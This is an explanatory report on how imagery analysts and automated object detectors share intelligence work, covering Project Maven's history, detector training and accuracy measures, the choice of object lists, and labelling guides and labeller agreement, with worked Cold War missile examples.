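# Analysts and automated detectors in intelligence work: choosing the objects, checking the output and dividing the labour

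## What a detector does and what an imagery analyst does

Imagery analysis is the part of intelligence work that draws conclusions from satellite, aircraft and drone pictures of the ground. For most of its history, people searched the images themselves without software, as photo interpreters in Washington did when they found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Over the past decade, armed forces and intelligence agencies have added software that searches the images first and marks the vehicles, ships, launchers or buildings in them. This software is called a detector, and engineers train it on labelled examples until it can mark objects of chosen types. The best-known effort to build detectors for military use is Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017.

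Agencies turned to detectors because they were collecting far more imagery than their analysts could review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Precise military figures are not public, so CSIS cites a commercial estimate from 2022, when the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, said a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of images from its satellites. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts working every day. CSIS does not give the calculation behind the estimate, and analysts do not need to study every image of empty ocean, but there would still be a shortage even if the estimate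 were ten times too high.

The other worry was that analysts' attention would lapse. At a public demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of people who watch surveillance video for up to 16 hours a day, "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things." DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration.

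Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, traces the wish to automate the search to the Cold War, when US photo interpreters already had more satellite film than they could handle. The target-recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s failed too easily when weather, lighting or terrain changed, and analysts concluded that only people could read a complicated scene. Deep learning, the method behind today's detectors, weakened that conclusion, but analysts kept the habits they had built on it. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency responsible for maps and imagery intelligence. He wants much wider use of detectors and complains that US agencies still do most of their imagery analysis by hand.

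### Making and running a detector

The work starts with an object list, which sets out the types of object the detector should find. Maven's first list had 38 classes, chosen with the fight against the Islamic State in mind, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Labellers then go through sample images, draw a box around every listed object and name its type. Each box and type that a labeller records is a label. The sample also has to include scenes with no listed objects and scenes with things that only look like them, because a detector for launchers, for example, also needs examples of things that aren't launchers.

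The next step is to train the detector. It is usually a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns the pixels of an image into a list of boxes. A training program runs a labelled image through the network, measures how far the resulting boxes and type names differ from the labels, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times across the whole collection of examples. Training takes a great deal of computing power, which is why the Pentagon was buying graphics processors in 2017 while it was organising its labels.

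The network learns whatever patterns in the pixels separate the labelled objects from everything else. Nobody writes a rule such as "a launcher has eight wheels and a long tube". The patterns may be the wheels and the tube, or the concrete pad on which most launchers in the sample happened to stand. Engineers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and use them to test the finished detector.

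The software cuts a large satellite image into tiles and runs each one through the network. It processes video the same way, one frame at a time. The output is a set of detections, each with a box, a type and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can safely be read as a 90 per cent chance that the detection is correct only if someone has checked the detector against images whose contents are known and found that about nine in ten detections with that score are correct.

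In the last step, the software hides every detection that scores below a threshold and shows the analyst the rest. On the screens of Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for this kind of data, these detections appear as yellow boxes over the image. People choose the threshold and can change it without retraining the detector.

### Four outcomes and two measures

For any one place in an image, there are four possible results.

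| | The detector marks it | The detector leaves it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| **A listed object is there** | Hit | Miss |
| **No listed object is there** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Engineers sum these up in two measures. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it marks:

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

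Suppose engineers cut a picture of a supply depot into 50 tiles. Twenty of them hold one truck each and 30 hold none. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector marks 18 tiles, and 15 of those hold a truck. That makes 15 hits, 3 false alarms, 5 misses and 27 correct rejections. Precision is 15 ÷ 18, or 83 per cent. Recall is 15 ÷ 20, or 75 per cent.

Now someone raises the threshold to 0.8 without changing the network. Only 11 marks remain, 10 of them on trucks, so precision rises to 91 per cent (10 ÷ 11) and recall falls to 50 per cent (10 ÷ 20). A higher threshold can never add a hit, so recall can only stay level or fall. Precision usually rises, but it may not if the detector gives high scores to its mistakes. A claim that a detector is "90 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and where the threshold was set. Precision also depends on how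 common the object is in the images searched, since more empty scenes mean more chances for a false alarm.

Neither formula counts the places the detector correctly left unmarked. This is convenient, because nobody can say how many such places a landscape contains unless the image is divided into a grid of tiles. But the unmarked part of the image is the difficult part for the analyst. A false alarm appears on the screen, where a person can examine and reject it. A miss has no box, so it looks the same as a place the detector was right to leave unmarked.

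### From image to report

An analyst's job begins before there is an image and continues well after someone has found the objects in it. NGA's 2009 job description for geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) analysts, *GEOINT Analyst (Imagery Intelligence)*, includes requesting imagery, extracting information from it, researching other kinds of intelligence, filling databases and producing written, graphic and spoken reports. The subjects include the structure, capabilities and intentions of foreign forces. Of the analyst's tasks, only extracting information from imagery overlaps much with what a detector does.

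People in the trade distinguished identifying an object from judging its significance long before detectors could do part of the job. Training material from the Civil Air Patrol, the volunteer auxiliary of the US Air Force, separates an "imagery reader" from an "imagery analyst". A reader shown a large installation with tall stacks and electrical switchyards only identifies it as a power station, while an analyst also judges its significance in the surrounding area. When the subject is military forces, the analyst judges their intent and their ability to deploy, move or attack.

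In a hypothetical case, a detector puts twelve boxes marked "truck" on an image of a barracks. An analyst can check whether each box contains a truck by looking at the image again. To conclude that the unit is preparing to move, the analyst has to know how many trucks normally stand there, whether any of the twelve are fuel tankers, whether trucks also gathered there before last year's exercise, and what is known about the unit from intercepted messages or other reports. The trucks might be lined up for an inspection, in which case all twelve detections could be correct but the judgement would be wrong, and looking at the same image again would not reveal the error.

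It is hard to establish how much of an analyst's day went on just looking before Maven. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed the project, said that routine tasks that came with watching drone video took up 80 per cent of the day. Analysts typically typed what they spotted into a spreadsheet by hand. In an interview that CSIS quotes, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project from day to day, later recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data from separate systems and 3 per cent analysing it. These figures can hardly be measurements of the same working day. Both men were also explaining why their project was necessary, so the figures are better taken as complaints about drudgery than as the results of a time study.

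The boundary between finding and interpreting is also less fixed than it appears in the barracks example. Maven Smart System now includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A former NGA technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections, pick out patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. Software is therefore starting to do part of the analyst's work, but the language models are separate from the detector and rely on its output, including any errors.

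Several other people contribute to the result. Labellers make the training examples. For Maven in 2017, an outside company supplied labelling services on classified and unclassified networks, and the Pentagon's own workforce used them to label its data. Engineers, many of them at contractors, train the detector and fit it into existing systems. Subject-matter experts know the objects. A missile specialist can say whether the tube on a truck is a launcher or a drainpipe, which a labeller may be unable to tell. An experienced analyst is sometimes also the expert. Commanders and policymakers act on the reports and increasingly see the detections for themselves. Pierson points out that analysts are personally responsible for conclusions that may influence military action. This partly explains why many still prefer to examine the images themselves.

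### Project Maven and Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 under the name Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the narrow first task of helping analysts with drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to organise a labelling effort, obtain algorithms, find the computing power and add the results to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints, starting with object detection, classification and alerts. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and its tools were soon in use against the Islamic State. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir replaced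 it and has been the main contractor since.

In 2022 the Pentagon divided Project Maven. It assigned the imagery work, including building detectors, to NGA, which took over in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed its text functions. On 7 November 2023 NGA's share became a program of record, a formally approved programme in the defence budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Now that Maven is a program of record, NGA looks at LLMs*.

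Maven Smart System is separate from NGA's Maven, despite the similar name. It is a Palantir platform that displays the detections NGA's Maven produces, along with many other kinds of data. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a map that combines boxes marking vehicles in satellite images with troop records, logistics and supply-chain data. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detected object, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and order the strike from the same screen. Maven's detections also go to other platforms, so an analyst may work with them without ever opening Maven Smart System.

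News reports often use "Maven" to mean the platform alone. *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), for instance, describes Maven as command-and-control software. This usage affects what user counts mean. In September 2026, a senior Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That total counts users of the platform, many of whom may be looking at supply routes, so it does not show how many people check a detector's marks.

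On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record in its own right by the end of the fiscal year in September. He gave the department 30 days to move oversight of the platform from NGA to CDAO, and assigned future contracts with Palantir to the Army. The order covers the platform's administration, oversight and support, but its effect on the detectors is less clear. Manson, who has written a book on the project, told DefenseScoop that as she read the text nothing would change for NGA's Maven, "in theory", and that she meant to check (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). If she is right, one organisation builds the detectors and another runs the platform where most users see their output.

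## Deciding which objects the detector should find

A detector can mark only the types of object on its list. If missile launchers are not on the list, the software will leave a launcher unmarked, however clearly it shows in the image, or mark it as a truck. The list also determines what labellers must label and what engineers can test, so a mistake in it takes a lot of work to correct.

There is little public evidence on how agencies draw up these lists. It consists of a few published lists, some accounts of Maven's early years, and declassified Cold War reports in which analysts explained what they looked for at missile bases. Those reports predate today's detectors, but the analysts also had to turn a question about a foreign force into a list of things visible from above.

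### Who has a say

A commander or policymaker has a question, and a subject-matter expert knows which objects would help to answer it. An engineer knows what a network can learn from the available images, and a vendor may already sell a detector for certain types of object.

Long before Maven, US forces had a procedure in which experts worked out which objects to look for from the commander's purpose. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Theater Missile Defense* (2002) is a manual for analysts who search for mobile missiles. The analysts start with worksheets on the commander's mission and objectives, then fill in others on the missile force's equipment and ground vehicles. They break the equipment down by function to work out which bases, depots and field sites the force must have. They then check the list of sites with specialists elsewhere,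 including country analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and staff at the Missile and Space Intelligence Center. A detector adds a further difficulty, because software has to be able to learn the chosen objects from examples.

Any one of these people would probably draw up a poor list alone. A commander is likely to ask for a conclusion, such as a warning that the enemy is about to attack. That is a reasonable request, but a labeller can't mark it in an image. Commanders also think about the war they are fighting. Maven's first 38 classes served the campaign against the Islamic State, and a list made only for that purpose would be little use for watching a navy.

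Experts can also make the opposite mistake of listing clues that only an expert could use. In *Probable SS-X-25 Mobile ICBM Signature* (1984), photo interpreters at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, the main US centre for such work, reported clearings and possible marks in the snow at a Soviet test site. They thought the levelling jacks of a missile launcher had probably made them. The observation was clever, but the marks would be a bad entry on an object list because they appear only in winter and few pictures of them exist.

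An engineer deciding alone would favour types of object with plenty of labelled pictures and high test scores. Airliners meet both criteria, being large, similar to one another and usually parked on plain concrete, but the commander is seldom worried about them. A vendor has a reason to offer types that many customers will buy. A single customer has to pay for adding a rare launcher, and may be tempted to accept the broader label "ground vehicle" instead and change the question to fit it.

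The analysts and troops who will use the software also have a say, though often late. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Maven's developers gave unfinished versions to people who knew drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and quickly learned from them when the work was going in the wrong direction. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, that special operations troops in Somalia found an early version useless and disconnected it. They later found that marks on people and vehicles sometimes helped. More than half of the detections were still wrong at that point, so the choice of objects may not have been the reason they disconnected the early version.

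The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later gave users a more regular part in developing Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes 90-day cycles in which Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps officer responsible, set goals for the developers, and soldiers tried the results in exercises. He set goals instead of fixed requirements so that both the corps and the developers could change course.

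Users clearly influenced Maven, but none of these accounts identifies who approved or removed object types. Probasco leaves out the details of the system because it is in military use, and Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. NGA writes that working close to its users helps it understand their requirements and that it wants analysts to give its models more feedback, but it does not say who decides.

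### Four tests for a candidate object

A candidate object should help answer a real question, be visible at the sensor's resolution, look different enough from other things to be told apart, and appear in enough images to train the detector.

An object is relevant if someone would reach a different conclusion when it was present, absent or more numerous than usual. Many objects at a military base are irrelevant by this standard. For example, a detector could count the tennis courts, but a commander would learn nothing about an attack from a change in their number.

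Which objects an analyst can identify depends on the image. Imagery analysts rate images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), according to what a trained person can make out in them. The *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* gives examples for each level, and IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) converts the levels into metres of ground resolution, roughly the smallest gap at which two things still look separate. At level 3 (2.5 to 4.5 metres), an analyst can tell whether support vehicles are present at a mobile missile base. An analyst needs level 5 (0.75 to 1.2 metres) to tell the launcher of an SS-25, a Russian road-mobile missile, from its support van, and must also know the base and see the vehicles without camouflage. Reading a truck's registration number requires level 9 (finer than 10 centimetres).

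These levels describe what people can see in an image, so engineers still have to find out what a detector can do with the same image. Pixel counts give a rough idea. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank hull seven metres long spans about 23 pixels. At three metres per pixel it spans two or three, which is too few to show the shape of the turret, however much the detector is trained.

An object can be clearly visible and still be a poor choice for a detector because something else looks like it. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) reports a network that named vehicles correctly in 97.75 per cent of radar images but mistook some T-72 tanks for bulldozers, possibly because both looked rectangular. Military forces also own look-alikes of their own equipment. The CIA's *Soviet SS-20 IRBM Equipment Update* (1984) describes vehicles that Soviet missile units used for driver training.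 Analysts could recognise a training launcher because its canister had a different shape and was held by three bands instead of the real launcher's five, but they could not tell training support vans from working ones.

The number of training examples a detector needs depends on how much the pictures vary. A standard set of radar images has between 233 and 299 training pictures for each vehicle type, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). That can be enough for a high score on this set, partly because the training and test pictures show the same individual vehicles from angles only two degrees apart. Maven had to work with images that varied in altitude, viewing angle and resolution. People labelled more than 150,000 images for its first training sets, and the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018,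 as the Bulletin reported. An even split of 150,000 images over 38 classes would give about 4,000 each, although real collections are never that even.

The tests often conflict. A new missile launcher may be the most important object in a country, and for that reason there may be only three pictures of it.

### A worked case: is a missile unit leaving its base?

Suppose a policymaker in the early 1980s wants to know whether Soviet SS-20 units are leaving their bases. The SS-20 was an intermediate-range nuclear missile carried on large trucks that could drive into the countryside. No agency has published a list of objects to detect for this question, but declassified reports contain enough to reconstruct a plausible one.

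An expert would do better to start with a departure that somebody has already seen than with everything the unit owned, which would be far too much. The CIA estimated that a single regimental base had between 110 and 170 vehicles. In January 1982 photo interpreters spotted a convoy of 11 vehicles, including at least two launchers, that was probably about to leave a base near Novosibirsk. About four hours later, another image showed four probable missile support vans setting up in a clearing 15 kilometres from the base, with two probable armoured personnel carriers on the road nearby. The clearing had been empty in the earlier image. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *SS-20 Deployment Novosibirsk SSM Complex, USSR* (1982) records the sequence.

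With that departure as a guide, the expert and the engineer can go through the candidates together.

| Candidate | Why it bears on the question | Main difficulty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | The unit cannot fire without it | Garages hide it; training launchers look similar | List it |
| Missile support van | It sets up in the field during a deployment | Training vans look identical | List it as one type |
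| Garage with a sliding roof | An open roof may mean that something has changed inside | The image must show whether the roof is open | List "open" and "closed" as separate types |
| R-412 radio relay set | It connects units far from base | Analysts had seen only one in the field | Leave it out until there are more pictures |
| Jack marks in snow | They may show where a launcher stood | Winter only, and very few pictures | Leave it to analysts |
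| Convoy | It is the most direct sign of departure | It is an arrangement of vehicles | Work it out from the detections |

This gives a list of four types: launcher, support van, open garage and closed garage. The engineer would probably add "other heavy truck", so that the network also learns the vehicles it is most likely to confuse with launchers. A separate, much simpler program could then raise an alert when several listed vehicles stand in a line on a road leading out of the base.

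The expert's clearest contribution is adding the support van to the list. Someone who knew only that missiles were important would have listed only the launcher. At Novosibirsk, the vehicles in the clearing were probably all support vans and those on the road nearby were probably personnel carriers, so a detector with only "launcher" on its list would have marked nothing in that part of the second image. The engineer removes the radio set, which an expert would want to keep. The policymaker has to accept that "leaving" is not on the finished list.

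### How detailed the types should be

The same tank can go on a list as "vehicle", "tracked vehicle", "tank" or "T-72". Pierson argues that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, its newer Russian descendant. The difference can have operational, legal and escalation consequences. Both armies in Ukraine use T-72s, for example, so a commander ordering a strike on one there needs more than the word "tank" to know whose it is.

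Pierson's distinction is a useful default, but the right level of detail depends on the question, and the department asking it is only a rough guide. NCAP's *NATO Target Reporting Categories*, a guide to what NATO imagery analysts had to report, required them to identify military vehicles by role and designation, because this could reveal which larger formation was in the area. If one division has T-90s and its neighbour has T-72s, the model of tank shows which division has moved, so analysts can need that detail even when no one is choosing a target. Other analytical questions need less detail than "tank or truck". *Scalable Dynamic Origin-Destination Demand Estimation Enhanced by High-Resolution Satellite Imagery Data* (2025), which estimates traffic between places, used a satellite dataset with eight kinds of truck but trained its detector on just four types: car, truck, other vehicle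 and non-vehicle.

Dividing objects into finer types requires more training pictures, because the detector needs examples of each type. In the standard radar set, the type "T-72" has 299 training pictures. *New SAR target recognition based on YOLO* (2021) describes an experiment that divided the T-72 into eight variants, which the researchers called almost indistinguishable. The experiment used between 296 and 299 training pictures for each variant, or 2,386 in all. Collecting eight times as many pictures is possible on a test range, where the tanks can be positioned for the sensor. It is much harder with a foreign army, which has no reason to help and may modify its tanks in the meantime. Pierson warns that such changes can quickly make detectors trained on a fixed collection out of date.

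Finer types also produce more errors, even when the detector finds the same objects. Suppose an image contains 100 tanks, some of them T-72s and the rest T-90s. A detector with the single type "tank" marks 90 of them and nothing else, so its recall is 90 per cent and its precision 100 per cent. A second detector boxes the same 90 tanks but must also name the model, and gets 72 right. Each of the 18 wrong names counts as a miss for one model and a false alarm for the other, so the second detector's recall is 72 per cent and its precision 80 per cent (72 ÷ 90), even though every box contains a tank.

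Real results show a similar pattern, though the causes are harder to separate. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, trained a detector on a public satellite dataset in three ways and scored it by average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds into one number. Passenger and cargo planes scored between 61 and 67 per cent. Pickup trucks, one of the dataset's eight specific kinds of truck, scored below 1 per cent every time, even though the dataset contained more than a thousand of them. Small size cannot fully explain this, since small cars scored above 35 per cent. But small cars were also the second most common type in the dataset, so the pickup trucks' low scores may reflect fewer examples as well as a resemblance to other vehicles. These were first attempts with an early detector, so the gap between types is more informative than the scores themselves.

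People can keep both options open by labelling in detail where they are sure and letting the detector work with broader types. "T-72" and "T-90" can later be merged into "tank" just by renaming the labels, whereas splitting "tank" would require someone to look at every picture again. The analyst can then name the model in the few cases where it matters. This takes some of the time the detector was supposed to save, but it leaves the hardest distinction to a person who can also consult other reports.

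### Lists in the public record

xView is the best-documented list. The Pentagon's innovation unit and NGA assembled the dataset to encourage new tools for national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). DigitalGlobe, a satellite company that later became part of Maxar, also took part. The dataset contains about a million labelled objects of 60 types. Seven are general, such as "truck" and "maritime vessel", 44 are more specific types under those headings, and nine stand alone, such as "helipad".

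Lam and colleagues write that they began with a wide group of categories and reduced it to 60, but they don't say who made the cuts or by what rule. Their stated aims suggest that research interests had a large influence, because they wanted a dataset that would test computer vision on small objects, rare categories and fine distinctions. The experts' documented role came later, when professional imagery analysts and some of the co-authors labelled sample areas that the team used to check the ordinary labellers' work. The analysts may also have helped to choose the categories, since three of the authors worked at NGA, but the paper does not record this.

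The resulting list is overwhelmingly civilian. It has cement mixers, yachts, tanks for liquids and five kinds of railway vehicle, but no armoured vehicle, warship or missile launcher. The number of examples also varies widely, from hundreds of thousands for the most common types to fewer than 1,000 for the rarest, according to *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025). An agency could use xView to train a detector on overhead images in general, but would have to add its own objects and pictures before the detector could help with most military questions.

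The Department of Defense said that Maven's early list had 38 classes and what they were for, but not what they were called or who chose them. The software that reached the Middle East in December 2017 identified people, vehicles and different types of building, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. If that description is complete, the team put broad types into use first, even if the 38 classes included finer ones.

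A more recent list comes from Luno, an NGA programme that buys analysis from commercial companies. In June 2025 Maxar (2025) announced an order to detect "various classes of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars" at many specified places. NGA wanted to count and classify the objects and to spot trends and anomalies. The four groups suit that purpose. All are large enough to see from a commercial satellite, and because armies move heavy equipment by rail, an unusual number of railcars near a border may be an early sign of a build-up. Maxar has not made public how finely it divides the groups. It is also unclear from the announcement, a vendor's press release, whether NGA specified the types or chose from what Maxar already offered.

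The order of events is clearer in an NGA request from March 2026. The agency published a list of features it wanted software to extract, including buildings, roads, power lines, pipelines, runways and helipads, and then asked companies what they could provide. It wanted accuracy of at least 90 per cent, with a goal of 99 per cent for some types, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI* (2026). But these are map features, which mostly stay in place and which nobody is trying to hide, so the request is weak evidence of how NGA chooses which military equipment to detect.

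### What a list leaves out

A detector will miss any object that is not on its list, unless it mistakes the object for one that is. The user gets no warning of a miss, because the object produces no box and no low score. People can overlook new equipment as well. In 1984 the CIA reported a new SS-20 support vehicle that differed so little in size from an existing one that the Soviets might already have deployed it widely without analysts recognising it. But the analysts could record a detail that puzzled them, a small turret on some of the vans, and suggest that it was either a gun mount or an optical sight. A detector whose only label for these vehicles is "support van" would draw a box around the vehicle without recording the turret.

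Agencies can add a new type of object to a detector once somebody has noticed it, so somebody must still look at images for things the detector was not built to find. NGA hopes that generative AI will help discover more new types of objects, but gives no results.

Activities and intentions are missing for a different reason. NCAP's guide required NATO analysts to report a unit's type, strength, deployment, operational status and direction of movement. Detections can contribute to several of these, particularly strength, but an analyst has to combine them with knowledge of how the unit is organised and what it normally does. Even a correct report that a missile unit has left its base gives little indication of why it left. According to *A note on mobile missiles* (2021), about 20 per cent of mobile missile regiments would normally be on patrol or at field positions, and all of them would leave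 their bases in a crisis. The warning sign is therefore many departures at once, since a single departure is routine. This is why it mattered that the interpreters at Novosibirsk in 1982 had images of all five bases in the area and saw no other deployments.

Two years later the pattern did look unusual. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Three Scaleboard (SS-12/22) Brigades Probably Out of Garrison* (1984) concerned three brigades with shorter-range missiles in the western Soviet Union. The interpreters relied largely on what had disappeared. At one base they had earlier counted five launchers, two resupply vehicles and two cranes, and now found a single missile-handling dolly. At two bases nobody had cleared the snow. A detector could have supplied the vehicle counts, which someone would still have had to compare with the earlier ones, but it would not have marked the uncleared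 snow. The interpreters concluded that the brigades had probably left their bases, but could not determine where they were or whether the move was permanent.

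## Labelling examples and revising the list

An object list gives only names, so before labellers can mark launchers, someone has to write down what counts as a launcher in an image. Experts often find that harder than recognising one. *Using Cognitive Task Analysis and Eye Tracking to Understand Imagery Analysis*, a study from the research organisation MITRE, describes a gap in skill between senior and junior analysts at NGA and notes that some expert knowledge is poorly documented. A junior analyst can at least ask a colleague, but a labeller at a contractor may have only the written instructions, and the labels are the only guidance the network gets.

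### From an expert's idea to a label

*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 10,738 military overhead images. Before labelling began, experts wrote a description of each type of object that covered its category, structure, surroundings and function.

Structure is the most useful part of a description for a labeller, because the labeller can compare it with the picture. Function is usually invisible from above. Surroundings help, but they can mislead. A labeller who has learned that launchers stand on concrete pads may label any blurred truck on a pad as a launcher and overlook a real one in a forest, which is probably the one the analyst most wants to find.

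An expert might first define the SS-20 launcher as "the vehicle that carries and fires the missile", which is correct but doesn't describe what a labeller should look for. A better definition would be "a long, heavy truck with a single cylindrical canister lying along it and five bands around the canister". A labeller can check each part of that if the image is sharp enough. Labellers will still have questions as soon as they start work, and the answers go into a labelling guide. An entry might look like this invented example.

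| Borderline case | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Canister raised for firing | Launcher | It is the same object in another position |
| Canister with three bands | Training launcher | Engineers can merge the two types later |
| Front half sticking out of a garage | Launcher, if part of the canister shows; box only what is visible | The detector will meet half-hidden launchers too |
| Long shape under a net | Uncertain | The labeller would be guessing |
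| Canister on the ground with no truck | Not a launcher | It cannot move or fire |
| Burnt-out launcher | Not a launcher | The user wants to count working ones |
| Crane, fuel tanker or pipe carrier | Other heavy truck | The detector needs to learn the look-alikes |

Some of these rules depend on what the detector is for. An analyst assessing damage after an air strike would want burnt-out launchers labelled.

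The guide also needs a rule on how tightly to draw the boxes, especially for small objects. Engineers compare two boxes by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, a measure called intersection over union. If two labellers draw boxes of 10 by 4 pixels around the same truck, and one box is one pixel further right and one lower, the boxes share 27 of the 53 pixels they cover, or 51 per cent. The same shift between two boxes of 100 by 40 pixels leaves an overlap of 93 per cent. Many tests count a detection as correct only if it overlaps the label by at least half, so a slightly misplaced label on a small truck can cause a good detection to be counted as an error.

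Even a simple label such as "vehicle" can mean different things in different datasets. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made detectors on European military footage and had to fit several civilian datasets to two types, "person" and "vehicle". For detectors trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, "vehicle" included bicycles, boats and aeroplanes. The team then retrained them on VisDrone, a set of drone pictures of Chinese cities, using "vehicle" for cars, vans, trucks and buses and leaving out the labels for two- and three-wheelers. Bicycles still appeared in the pictures, so the retraining probably taught the detectors not to count them as vehicles. That hardly matters to someone looking for tanks, but a similar mismatch over "launcher" would matter to someone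 looking for missile launchers.

### Examples of what the object is not

Pierson writes that in intelligence work negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. During training, the network normally treats any place without a box as background, so every labelled image supplies many negatives. But most of these are fields, roofs and roads, which look nothing like a launcher, and after a while the network learns very little from more of them. Training also requires examples of objects that the network might confuse with a launcher.

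Suppose, for example, that a simple classifier separates launchers from other trucks by length alone, with the dividing line halfway between the shortest launcher and the longest other truck. The launchers in the training set are 17, 18 and 19 metres long, and the other trucks are 7, 8 and 14 metres, the longest being a crane. The line therefore falls at 15.5 metres. Engineers could delete the 7-, 8-, 18- and 19-metre vehicles without moving the line, but if they deleted the crane, it would move to 12.5 metres and the classifier would classify every 14-metre crane as a launcher.

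In *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME*, Refael, Aides and colleagues (2025) prove the general version of this for classifiers that leave the widest possible gap between two groups. Only the examples at the edge of the gap determine the boundary. They extend the proof to some neural networks under idealised conditions. A full detector is much messier, and nobody knows in advance which examples will be at the edge, but the proof is a good reason to spend labelling time on cranes and pipe carriers.

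Negative examples can also break a false association, such as the one between launchers and concrete pads. If the engineer adds pictures of empty pads and pads with ordinary trucks, the detector can't lower its training error just by marking pads.

Treating everything without a box as background also causes a problem when a labeller overlooks a launcher, because the training program then uses it as an example of something that is not a launcher. An agency therefore needs people to search the training images thoroughly, including the parts where they don't expect to find anything.

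### When experts disagree

Two experts can read the same definition and still label the same image differently. An engineer can measure how often this happens by having them label the same set of images separately. In this example, experts A and B have each sorted the same 100 images.

| | B: launcher | B: not a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| **A: launcher** | 20 | 10 |
| **A: not a launcher** | 10 | 60 |

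They agree on 80 images, so their agreement is 0.80. Some of that would have happened by chance. Each expert chose "launcher" for 30 images. If both had handed out those 30 labels at random, they would have agreed on "launcher" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the images and on "not a launcher" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes 0.58 in total. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts used:

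kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Labels with a kappa of 0.52 are a poor basis for training a detector to find launchers. At least one expert saw a launcher in 40 of the images, and the experts agreed on only half of those.

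Raw agreement is even more misleading when the object is rare. If both experts had said "launcher" on 2 images and "not a launcher" on 90, and had disagreed on the other 8, with each saying "launcher" on 4 of them, their agreement would have risen to 0.92 but kappa would have fallen to about 0.29. Two people who nearly always say no will agree most of the time, whatever the images show.

Kappa measures whether labellers agree, not whether they are right. Two experts who were taught the same mistake would still score 1. Where possible, it is better to use images whose contents are known from another source, such as a record made by the people who parked the vehicles. Liezenga and colleagues' footage includes recordings made at a military site and at a testing facility, with known models such as the T-72 and the BMP-1, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle.

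The next step is to look at the 20 images on which the experts disagreed. Perhaps the ten that only A called launchers all show training launchers, which the definition did not mention. Adding a rule that these don't count would bring agreement to 0.90 and kappa to about 0.74. The engineer should confirm the improvement on fresh images, since both experts will remember the old ones.

The ten images that only B called launchers may show vehicles mostly behind trees. B may have guessed from the site, perhaps correctly, but a better definition won't reveal what the trees hide. "Uncertain" is the right label for these images, and engineers can then leave those patches out of both training and scoring. VisDrone comes with regions to ignore, and Liezenga and colleagues painted them plain grey so that the detectors would learn nothing from them. Labellers should use "uncertain" sparingly, though,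 because if they apply it to every difficult case, only the easy ones will remain and the detector will do better in tests than in use.

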